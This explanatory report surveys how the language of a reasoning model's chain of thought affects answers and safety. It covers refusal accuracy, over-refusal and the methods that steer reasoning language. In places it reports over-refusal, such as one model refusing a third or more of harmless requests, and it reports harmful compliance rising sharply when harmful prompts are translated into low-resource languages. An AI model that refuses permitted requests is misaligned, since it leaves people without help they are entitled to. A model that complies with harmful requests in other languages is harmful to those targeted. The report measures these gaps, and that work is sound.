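# Reasoning Language and Safety in Multilingual Reasoning Models

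## What is a reasoning language, and why could it affect safety?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it gives its final answer. The reasoning language is the language of that chain of thought, and it can differ from the user's language. For example, a model may receive a question in Bengali, work through it in English, and reply in Bengali. Researchers have asked how the reasoning language affects the accuracy of answers. They have also asked whether it affects safety by making a model more or less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

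The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a riddle to show what the chain of thought adds. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then reinterpreted the clues to fit. A reasoning system first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the correct answer, the coffee bean. Researchers often call this written reasoning the trace.

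The model writes both the trace and the answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. Special markers show where the trace ends and the answer begins. The answer therefore depends on the model's own trace as well as the user's message, so a sentence in the trace such as "this would hurt someone" can in principle make a refusal more likely.

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Models learn this behaviour in a later stage of training, not from the large amounts of text they are first trained on. In that later stage, developers give them example answers to imitate and reward the answers that people prefer. Most of this work has been in English, so the language of the reasoning trace could affect whether a model refuses.

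### One request, three languages

Each exchange with a reasoning model involves a prompt language, a reasoning language and an answer language, which can differ. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, set the reasoning language by fixing the first word or words of the reasoning trace, such as "Okay" for English, and the model then continues in that language. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, combined such opening words with written instructions. They told the model to reason either in the language of the question or in English, and in both cases to answer in the language of the question. An experimenter can therefore change only the language of the trace while keeping the prompt and the answer language the same.

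Suppose a man asks a model in Bengali how to put an app on his wife's phone that will secretly forward her messages to him. A model that reasons in English writes its trace in English, perhaps concluding that the man wants to spy on his wife without her consent and that it should not help. It then writes a refusal in Bengali. For this to work, the model has to understand the Bengali correctly, judge the request correctly in English, and carry that judgement over into its Bengali answer.

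A model that reasons in Bengali skips both changes of language. Nothing can get lost on the way into English or on the way back. But the judgement that this is spying, and that spying is a reason to refuse, now has to come out in a language of which the model has seen far less text and probably very few refusals. (The model could also answer in English, on either route. That would be of little use to a man who reads only Bengali, and most of the interest lies in the two routes that end in his own language.)

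Both routes exist in practice. In *GanitLLM*, Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar (2026) gave Bengali mathematics problems to Qwen3, a family of open models from China. It tended to reason in English and then answer in Bengali, even when told to reason in Bengali. Further training raised the share of Bengali in the trace from 14% to over 88%. The paper also notes that Bengali, although one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, made up only 0.026% of the text in one large model's training data, against 0.4% for Chinese. Languages with little training text are called low-resource, and those with a lot, such as English, French or German, are called high-resource.

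Reasoning in English about a prompt in another language, or English-pivot reasoning, differs from translating the prompt with a separate system. In English-pivot reasoning, a single model reads the original Bengali and still has it in context when it writes the answer. With a separate translator, the model that answers receives only the translation.

### Two ways to be wrong

The man might instead have asked how to move his own messages to a new phone. That request is worded similarly but is harmless, so a model that refuses it has also made a mistake. A safety test therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests.

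For harmful requests the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Over-refusal is the matching error on the other side, the refusal of a harmless request, and researchers report it as a share of all harmless requests. Refusal accuracy puts the two together:

refusal accuracy = (harmful requests refused + harmless requests answered) ÷ all requests

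Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The first model refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones, so it handles 95 + 70 = 165 of 200 correctly, a refusal accuracy of 82.5%. The second model refuses 88 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones, so it handles 88 + 95 = 183 correctly, or 91.5%. If each model gives a harmful answer to every harmful request it doesn't refuse, the attack success rates are 5% and 12%. The first model looks safer by attack success rate but clearly worse by refusal accuracy.

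Which model is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Refusal accuracy gives equal weight to harmful answers and needless refusals. The first model gives 7 fewer harmful answers and 25 more needless refusals, so it is better, despite its lower accuracy, if a harmful answer is more than 25/7, or about 3.6, times as bad as a needless refusal. Instructions for building a weapon seem to pass that threshold easily, but mild rudeness may not. The mix of requests also matters. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, which is probably closer to ordinary use, the first model's accuracy would fall to about 70% and the second's would rise to about 95%.

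In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. They use a measure closely related to refusal accuracy, subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones. The two invented models would score 65 and 83. When a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, this measure always ranks models in the same order as refusal accuracy.

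An attack success rate may also be low because the model did not understand the request, which is an important possibility in small languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of models' replies when they did not use an available tool. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, only 22.2% of such replies in Lao were refusals. The other 77.8% either avoided the language or misunderstood the request. The model usually did call the tool, so these percentages are based on few replies, but a model can still appear safe in Lao because it can do little in that language.

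Attack success rates are also hard to compare across studies. An attack success rate is the fraction of attacks that a judge, often another language model, counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies differ so much in what they count as success and in how they choose and repeat their attacks that many comparisons mean little. Differences between languages within one study, with the same prompts and judge, are much better evidence.

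### The gap between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, made such a comparison. They took 572 harmful English prompts, translated them into 13 other languages with Google Translate, and gave them to three models. They then translated the answers back into English, where WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe content and refusals, sorted them into refusals and compliance. Here are the shares of harmful prompts with which the models complied, in eight of the fourteen languages:

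| Prompt language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 11 of the 572 prompts in English and about 474 in Yoruba, a West African language and the most extreme case. The amount of text available in a language cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B complied far more often in Japanese than in Thai, even though Japanese has plenty of text. Machine translation also adds some noise, since the model may not recognize a garbled Yoruba prompt as harmful, and the reply goes through a second translation before the classifier reads it.

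All three models are from 2024 and answer without a reasoning trace. The table shows the gap that reasoning in English might close, but it doesn't measure any effect of reasoning.

The effect of prompt language on safety varies widely among more recent models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested harmful prompts in up to 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of them on average, both in English and in translation. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 0% on the original English prompts to 13.7% on translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B was most vulnerable in English, where the rate was 13.0%, compared with 5.3% on translated prompts.

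GPT-OSS-20B rarely gives harmful answers, but it also refused 32% of the harmless counterparts to harmful prompts in one test set and 45% in the other. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because the people who checked the counterparts agreed that they were harmless only 65% of the time. Even so, the model is much like the first of the two invented ones. Models of this sort give almost no harmful answers for an English trace to prevent, so it could help only by making them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

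### Why English reasoning might help, and why it might not

The case for reasoning in English starts from the fact that most safety training was done in English. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and observe that most safety methods were designed for English and rely on large labelled datasets that most languages do not have. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models to refuse in English only and found that this did not make them safe in other European languages, even for the same categories of harm.

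If the model restates a Bengali request in English before it answers, its context then includes an English description of the request. Its safety training dealt with English descriptions of harmful requests, so the hypothesis is that an English trace makes this training apply to a request it would otherwise hardly affect. The hypothesis predicts that, with the same model and the same Bengali prompts, an English trace will give higher refusal accuracy than a Bengali one. This prediction covers harmless requests too, so if an English trace only made the model refuse more of everything, the hypothesis would fail even if the attack success rate were low.

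The rival hypothesis is that reasoning in English about a prompt in another language does not help and may hurt, for example because meaning is lost. Saji and colleagues give an example from a Hindi arithmetic problem about a man who writes two letters a week to each of three pen pals. Each letter has five pages, and each page takes six minutes. When the model reasoned in English, it took the Hindi to mean two letters a week in total and got two hours. When it reasoned in Hindi, it read the sentence correctly and got the right answer, three hours. In a safety case, the lost detail could be the one that made the request harmful, such as a local slur or the everyday name of a poison, or the one that made it innocent. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that some harms change their meaning in translation, so that safety systems miss them.

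A model may also recognise the danger in its English trace and still give an unsafe answer in the user's language, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ACTR* for languages including Bengali. On this account, the failure happens when the model switches back to the user's language after the trace, so a better English trace would not prevent it.

The trace may also have little effect on whether a model refuses or complies, whatever language it is in. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open reasoning models at the first token of the trace. The classifier predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, and its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88% depending on the model. (Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates for refusals and for compliance, so guessing gives 50%.) When they turned thinking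 off, 70% to 97% of prompts still had the same outcome.

If the safety outcome is mostly settled before the model writes the first sentence of its reasoning trace, the language of the trace can change the outcome only for prompts where it is still unsettled, which in some models are as many as three in ten. Language might also have an effect from the start, because an experimenter who fixes the opening words of the trace changes the text that the model continues from.

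## Which language do models reason in by default?

Unless steered towards a particular language, a reasoning model usually reasons in English, even when the user writes in another language. Tam and colleagues measured this in four open models by running a language detector over the reasoning traces and the answers separately. The two larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in English about prompts in many languages and then answered in the language of the prompt. The trace and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases.

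There are exceptions, most easily seen in how the traces begin. Tam and colleagues also recorded the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) each model wrote on problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the language of each model's most common opening and the number of traces that began with exactly that phrase. The two R1-Distill models are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model.

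| Prompt language | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | English (248) | English (209) | English (489) | English (490) |
| Swahili | English (253) | English (173) | English (474) | English (494) |
| Japanese | Chinese (196) | Chinese (204) | English (208) | English (491) |
| Korean | Chinese (107) | Chinese (204) | Korean (220) | English (491) |
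| Russian | Russian (130) | Russian (278) | Russian (365) | Russian (490) |
| Chinese | Chinese (305) | Chinese (181) | Chinese (479) | Chinese (487) |

Some of the low counts only reflect varied wording, since an English trace can open with "Alright" instead of "Okay". For problems in low-resource languages, the models switch to English, and both larger models opened 499 Telugu traces with "Okay". But even Qwen3-30B-A3B opened nearly every Russian problem in Russian and nearly every Chinese one in Chinese, so the 90% figure can't hold for those two languages if the traces continued in the language they started in. For Japanese and Korean problems, the opening language varied by model. The smaller models most often opened in Chinese, while QwQ-32B tended to open in Korean for Korean problems and in either English or Japanese for Japanese ones.

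English has remained the default in 2026. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) examined traces on translated competition mathematics and on questions of regional knowledge. The models almost always reasoned in English, even when they answered in the user's language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined a case that should favour German, since both the question and the documents the model had to consult were in German, but the model still reasoned in English by default.

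Skorobogat and colleagues mainly tested six open models from 2025. Their results are good evidence about open models, but the strongest closed models could behave differently.

### English, drift and mixtures

Traces can depart from the user's language in different ways, the simplest being to use English throughout. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda et al., 2025) studied s1, a set of Qwen2.5 models further trained on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning. On mathematics questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in their traces were purely English.

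Most of the remaining sentences followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the prompt in the original language and then interprets it in English. In one Japanese question, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white, and the task is to find the total. In its English trace, the model quoted the Japanese clause about the white fibre and worked out that the Japanese word for "that" referred to the blue fibre. It then made up a slightly different Japanese sentence that would have changed the answer, and noted that the question was worded differently. Its answer, three rolls, was correct.

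The model probably picked up this habit from its English training examples. In 68.3% of these examples, the reasoning quotes phrases and then discusses them, and at least half of those copy directly from the question.

An English trace can therefore preserve the user's wording by quoting it, which lets the model refer back to the original words as it reasons. That might prevent misreadings like the one in the Hindi pen-pal problem, although Yong and colleagues observed this quoting pattern only in mathematics. Copying can also fail, as in a German example from *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where the English trace dropped the umlaut from the river name Südask and the German trace kept it.

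A trace can also start in the user's language and drift into English. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai, 2025) found that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often switched to English partway through, even when the whole prompt was in one other language. Such a trace might open with "Primero", restate the problem in Spanish, and switch to English when the algebra starts. Opening words are therefore an imperfect guide to the rest of a trace, so the table above calls for some caution.

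Finally, a trace can switch back and forth between languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model found in English that the least common multiple is 60, switched to Chinese to check how many multiples of 60 there are up to 100, and returned to English to conclude that there is one.

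To measure mixing, Wang and colleagues detected the language of each line of a trace and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of lines in language i. A trace in a single language scores 0, and one with 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French scores about 1.03. Traces for English and Chinese prompts were mostly in the prompt's language, while those for Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts were more mixed. One 70-billion-parameter model combined Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic.

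Models mixed languages more on harder problems. In nine of ten models, entropy rose from 0.04–0.12 on elementary mathematics to 0.35–0.40 on college mathematics. Some of that rise may be an artifact of the detector, because advanced mathematics has many lines of symbols that belong to no particular language. But mixing also mostly increased in logic puzzles, which are written in ordinary words, as the number of characters grew from two to eight.

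### Where the default comes from

The usual explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns from a large amount of text, much of it English. If the model has seen more worked solutions in English than in other languages, it should reason better in English. Tam and colleagues tested this on the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, before any later training. They gave it problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, and began its solutions for it in different languages. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

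The model did much better with English openings than with the others. It solved 13% of the problems with either a Korean or a Russian opening, and 20% with a Swahili one. The model probably doesn't reason better in Swahili than in Russian, since the test was small and the model may have switched to English after the Swahili opening.

Most of the shift to reasoning in English must happen after pretraining, judging by *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), which compared Qwen3 models before and after the later stages of training. On Chinese problems, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base reasoned in Chinese 51% of the time and in English 24%. The figures for Japanese were almost the same. In most of the finished Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only one of ten non-English languages in which at least 2.5% of reasoning traces matched the prompt's language. The 8-billion-parameter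 version also reached that mark in German and Russian.

After pretraining, developers train the model on long reasoning traces, most of them in English. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), two of the most widely used open collections, OpenThoughts3 and the first release of NVIDIA's Nemotron data, contain only English traces. Qwen3's developers have not published the mix of languages in their traces.

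The s1 models are Qwen2.5 models with extra training on 1,000 English traces. Before that training, they replied in the language of the question, even when Yong and colleagues put eight worked examples in English into the prompt. Afterward, they replied mainly in English. Because this compares the same models before and after one change, it is strong evidence that only 1,000 English traces are enough to make English the default.

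Training a model on traces in another language can make it reason in that language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained on Japanese traces reasoned in Japanese 100% of the time, even on tests with instructions entirely in English. *ReasonXL* (2026) also reports a shift in reasoning language after training on 2.5 million traces per language.

This may explain the Chinese openings in the table too. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 examples in English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues found that these models mixed languages more than the models they started from. For example, average entropy on the logic puzzles rose from 0.07 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.23 in its distilled version.

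Reinforcement learning can push a model towards English without any English traces to imitate. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

In the simplest case, the reward rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem written in Ukrainian. It writes six in Ukrainian, one of which is correct, and two in English, both correct. The mean reward is 3/8, so each correct attempt scores about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The English attempts average +1.29 and the Ukrainian ones −0.43. The model therefore becomes more likely to use English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

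*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports this effect in real training runs and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on school arithmetic problems in Ukrainian, rewarding it only for correct answers. The share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 83% to 0.3%, and accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Most of the change came abruptly, between about training steps 100 and 250.

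Two further experiments support the mechanism. When the researchers made the model's attempts less random, so that it would produce English by chance less often, the output stayed about 82% Ukrainian and accuracy reached only 64%. When they trained a small Qwen model on Korean problems, its output stayed 94% Korean with school arithmetic alone but fell to 14.5% Korean when they added harder problems, as expected if English helps most on problems that are hard for the model.

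The collapse depends on the model and the language. The Llama model kept reasoning mostly in Thai when trained on Thai problems, while the small Qwen model collapsed in Thai but not in Ukrainian. Both stayed above 92% in Chinese and Japanese on school arithmetic. Only OLMo2-1B, which had learned mostly from English text, collapsed in all five languages.

Reinforcement learning can even move a model away from English. Dobler and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base an extra reward for correct answers reached by reasoning in English. This worked in most languages, but on Chinese problems the share of English traces fell from 24% to 2.8% while the Chinese share rose from 51% to 90%. On Japanese problems, the Japanese share rose to 96%. It seems that reinforcement learning can strengthen whichever language the model already uses more or reasons in more successfully, which is often but not always English.

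English reasoning traces in the training data are therefore the best-supported explanation for why models reason in English by default. Reinforcement learning can also cause this, but only in some models and languages, and developers can prevent it by rewarding the model for keeping to the user's language. Pretraining matters mainly because it makes switching to English advantageous.

### Does the model also work in English internally?

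A model may write its trace in one language and do its internal computation in another, or in no language at all. Wang and colleagues examined this with the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at an intermediate layer into the word the model would write if it stopped there. For Hindi puzzles, the intermediate layers of a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 mostly gave words in the Latin alphabet, and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, appeared only in the last layers.

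As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the intermediate layers and the written trace. The correlations between the two shares ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 across three models in Hindi and Arabic. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only seven levels of difficulty and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will correlate.

Wang and colleagues also controlled the trace directly by blocking every token outside a chosen script during reasoning, then letting the model write its answer freely. Restricting the reasoning to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose when models reasoned in Latin or Chinese characters, and was lowest when they reasoned in the puzzle's own script. But it fell on English and French puzzles when models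 had to reason in Chinese characters, and on Chinese puzzles when they had to use the Latin alphabet.

If the models' own mixtures of languages were already the best way to solve these problems, blocking part of the mixture would not have helped. The default is better seen as a habit from training that often happens to be useful. (The experiment controlled scripts, and the Latin alphabet also serves French, Spanish and Swahili, so it doesn't isolate the effect of English.)

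Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, asked how much of the work happens before the model writes it down. They made three models distilled from R1 reason in the language of the question, in 11 languages. Then they cut the traces short at various points and had the model answer immediately. Their measure of this unwritten, or latent, reasoning is

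LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

where r is the fraction of the trace that the model keeps and a(r) is its accuracy at that point. The term g(r) is the share of correctly solved problems for which the answer already appears in the part of the trace that remains. A model therefore gets a high score if it can answer correctly before it has written the answer down.

On school arithmetic, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German, 0.44 in Bengali and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, the score was close to zero in every language, with 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. Some of the early answers came from memory. When Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem that the models had solved without a reasoning trace, the models still gave the old answer roughly 30% of the time.

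Liu and colleagues also compared the model's internal states at matching points in English and non-English traces. The states for German, Russian and Chinese were closer to the English ones than those for Swahili or Telugu were. For German, the similarity was almost as strong when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so it doesn't come only from reaching the same number. They conclude that latent reasoning follows an English-centred pathway, especially in high-resource languages. But German and English traces may also resemble each other because the model uses language-independent concepts in both.

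Under either interpretation, the model internally processes a German trace much like an English one, and a Swahili trace less so. All this evidence comes from math problems. Refusing a request may be more like solving an easy problem than a hard one, since Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before the model had written any of its trace. If the pattern carries over to safety, switching the trace to English should change a model's refusals more for Swahili prompts than for German ones.

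## How is a model made to reason in a chosen language?

A developer can steer the reasoning language in five main ways: ask for a language in the prompt, write the first words of the reasoning trace, block the tokens of other languages, train the model on example traces, or reward it for reasoning in the chosen language. The first three affect one response at a time and leave the model unchanged. The last two change the model, which takes more resources but can change its default reasoning language.

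| Method | What the developer provides | What it does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence or solved examples in the prompt | Makes the language more likely | The model reasons in its default language anyway |
| Prefill | The first word or words of the trace | Gives the model a text to continue | The trace changes language later |
| Token blocking | A list of allowed tokens | Gives all other tokens a probability of zero | The list is too short, or other languages share its tokens |
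| Supervised fine-tuning | Example traces, often thousands | Trains the model to imitate them | The model stops switching language on request |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for the language of each trace | Makes high-scoring attempts more likely | The score is too small to outweigh accuracy |

### Instructions and solved examples

Instructing a model to reason in a particular language works best when the model already prefers that language. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave 1,000 Greek questions to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Every reasoning trace was in English when they told the model to reason in English, but none were in Greek when they told it to reason in Greek. About 72% of those traces were in English, and most of the others mixed the Greek and Latin alphabets. Researchers who rely on instructions alone therefore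 have to check the language of the traces, because both sets may be in English.

Researchers were steering language models towards English before reasoning models existed. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) had professional translators put 250 school arithmetic problems into ten languages to create a test called MGSM. They showed each model up to six solved examples and then a new problem. For German problems, one version used examples with German questions and German steps, and another used German questions with English steps. In a third, Google Translate turned everything into English first.

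Averaged over the ten languages, GPT-3 solved 23.7% of the problems with steps in the language of the question, 29.2% with English steps and 44.8% after translation. PaLM, a much stronger Google model, solved 46.7%, 50.1% and 54.2%. But PaLM did slightly better on Thai problems with Thai steps than with English ones.

GPT-3 solved 0.4% of the Telugu problems when it reasoned in Telugu, 5.6% when it reasoned in English, and 42.8% when the problems were first translated into English. It could do the arithmetic but apparently couldn't understand the questions in Telugu, and reasoning in English did little to fix that.

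Huang and colleagues (2023) turned reasoning through English into a general prompt, called cross-lingual-thought prompting. According to *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), the template has the model translate the problem into English and then solve it step by step in English. Because the same model translates and solves the problem, this method is close to the English-pivot reasoning of today's models, except that the translation is a separate written step.

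### Writing the first words of the trace

A prefill is a fixed opening for the reasoning trace, placed directly after the marker that starts it. Text that begins in Spanish usually continues in Spanish, so even one Spanish word can be enough to make the model reason in Spanish.

Tam and colleagues chose their prefill phrases from the models' own outputs. They prompted each model in each language, collected the traces written in that language, and used the most common opening as the prefill, for example "Primero" for Spanish. Some of these openings were very rare. QwQ-32B began only 3 of its 500 Spanish traces with "Primero", and it had no Telugu opening, so they used one from another model.

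With these prefills, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which otherwise reason mostly in English, kept to the chosen language in over 97% of cases.

Prefills were less reliable in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With a Japanese prefill, 75% of its traces on Japanese problems were in Japanese and about 15% were in Chinese. With the same prefill on English problems, the language detector found Chinese in 75% of traces.

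A prefill can also change more than the language. The English phrase was "Okay", while the Spanish and Japanese ones mean "first", which suggests a plan with several steps. That difference is probably small, but it means that comparing prefills doesn't isolate the effect of language. Prefilling also requires control over the trace, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

### Blocking the tokens of other languages

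At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Blocking restricts the choice to a set A of allowed tokens:

p′(t) = p(t) ÷ Σ p(s), summing over all s in A

Token blocking sets the probability of every token outside an allowed set to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the model gives an English word 90% and two Japanese tokens 6% and 2%, allowing only the two Japanese tokens raises them to 75% and 25%. Unlike a prefill, the block applies throughout the trace, so the model cannot drift into a language whose tokens are all blocked.

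The difficulty is deciding what goes on the list. Tam and colleagues found 4,225 tokens for Chinese in the Llama 3 vocabulary but only 1,410 for Japanese, which leaves the model few ways to express itself. Chinese and Japanese also share many characters, and most European languages share the Latin alphabet. (Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their study of language mixing by blocking whole scripts.)

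Tam and colleagues compared blocking and prefills on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On Chinese problems, 92% of traces were in Chinese with blocking and 74% with prefills, while accuracy was 73.6% with both. On Japanese problems, blocking produced a smaller share of Japanese traces than prefills (64% versus 75%) but higher accuracy (42.0% versus 32.6%). They report no significant difference in performance between the methods, but the Japanese accuracy gap amounts to 47 of 500 problems, more than chance would usually produce. Part of the gain may have come from the model reasoning less often in Japanese.

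### Training on example traces

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with reasoning traces and answers, and adjusts the model to give each token of these examples a higher probability. The model then tends to reason in the language of the traces, as the s1 models did after training on 1,000 English examples.

*PLUG* (2023) trained models to respond to a non-English instruction by first writing the instruction in English, then an English response, and finally a response in the user's language. *xCoT* (2024) also trained models to restate questions in another language before solving them. Average accuracy over eleven languages was 40.6% when every question went through English, and 44.3% when questions in low-resource languages went through English and questions in high-resource languages went through other high-resource languages.

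Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2025), in *Reasoning Transfer for an Extremely Low-Resource and Endangered Language*, applied the idea to reasoning models and to Irish, which makes up less than 0.01% of a large collection of web text. For an Irish question x, an English trace C and an Irish answer y, their method trains both parts of

P(C, y | x) = P(C | x) × P(y | x, C)

The first part covers reading Irish and reasoning in English. The second covers writing the answer in Irish, given both the question and the reasoning trace. The two parts have equal weight by default.

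Tran and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 8,000 examples with Irish questions and 8,000 in English. For comparison, they trained another copy with Irish traces in place of the English ones. These are the shares of problems solved on the 2024 AIME, in English and in Irish, and on an Irish school-leaving exam:

| Training | AIME in English | AIME in Irish | Irish school exam |
|---|---|---|---|
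| None | 43.3% | 6.7% | 63.6% |
| Irish traces | 48.3% | 21.7% | 37.1% |
| English traces | 53.3% | 35.0% | 73.3% |

The tests are small, with 30 problems in the AIME and 55 in the school exam, but the advantage of English traces over Irish ones is large on both. On the part of the exam that describes real situations in ordinary Irish, accuracy rose from 32% to 59% with English traces and didn't change with Irish ones. The untrained model had written everything in English, so the training also taught it to answer in Irish.

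Training on Irish traces moved the model's parameters about 1.3 times as far as training on English traces. The English traces concentrated the changes in the first and last layers, which earlier research links to reading and writing a language. This fits the idea that the model kept its existing reasoning and learned mainly to read and write Irish. But a second model, DeepHermes-3, gained only about one question on each Irish test. It had little English reasoning to transfer, having solved under 2% of the English AIME problems before training.

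Training a model to reason in the user's language requires reasoning traces in that language, and few exist. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that fine-tuning on machine-translated English traces worked better than fine-tuning on traces that large models wrote directly in the target language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead chose traces written directly in Greek, because translators tended to turn a long trace into a summary that left out the false starts and corrections. Translating each trace paragraph by paragraph, as *MMATH* (2025) describes, may prevent this.

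A model can also be trained to match a copy of itself. In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), a fixed copy of the model, the teacher, receives a problem and its solution in English. The student receives only the problem, translated into one of 17 African languages, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The method used only 500 original problems. The researchers still added a prefill in both training and use, so they didn't rely on training alone to set the language.

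A model can learn to reason in a language without adopting it as its default. *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) reports that further training roughly doubled or tripled accuracy on competition mathematics when models had to reason in the target language. When the trained Qwen3-4B was free to choose the language, it still reasoned in another one about 40% of the time.

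### Rewarding the right language

Reinforcement learning can push a model into English when it rewards only correct answers, and a reward for language can push back. DeepSeek added one after an early version of its model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines this language-consistency reward as the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

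R(language) = words in the target language ÷ all words

A trace of 400 words with 300 in the target language scores 0.75. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

Adding a language score to the reward can change which attempts training favors. In the Ukrainian example from the previous section, one of six attempts in Ukrainian was correct, as were both attempts in English. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and the language score adds 1 for Ukrainian and 0 for English. The correct Ukrainian attempt then gets a reward of 2, and all the others get 1. The mean is 1.125, so the correct Ukrainian attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and every other attempt has −0.38. Without the language score, the English attempts had an advantage of +1.29, but training now makes them less likely. It also treats a correct answer reached in English the same as a wrong answer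 reached in Ukrainian, which could slow learning.

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency in the traces stayed stable during training with the reward but declined steadily without it. Mathematics scores were comparable with and without the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower with it. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the resulting traces easier to read.

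Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) used a much smaller reward to make the model reason in the user's language. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each attempt, it removed formulas and code from the problem, trace and answer, then used a classifier to identify the language of each. An attempt earned an extra 0.1 if all three languages matched, compared with 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.9 for a correct answer. Mistral also instructed the model in the prompt to write its thoughts in the language of the task.

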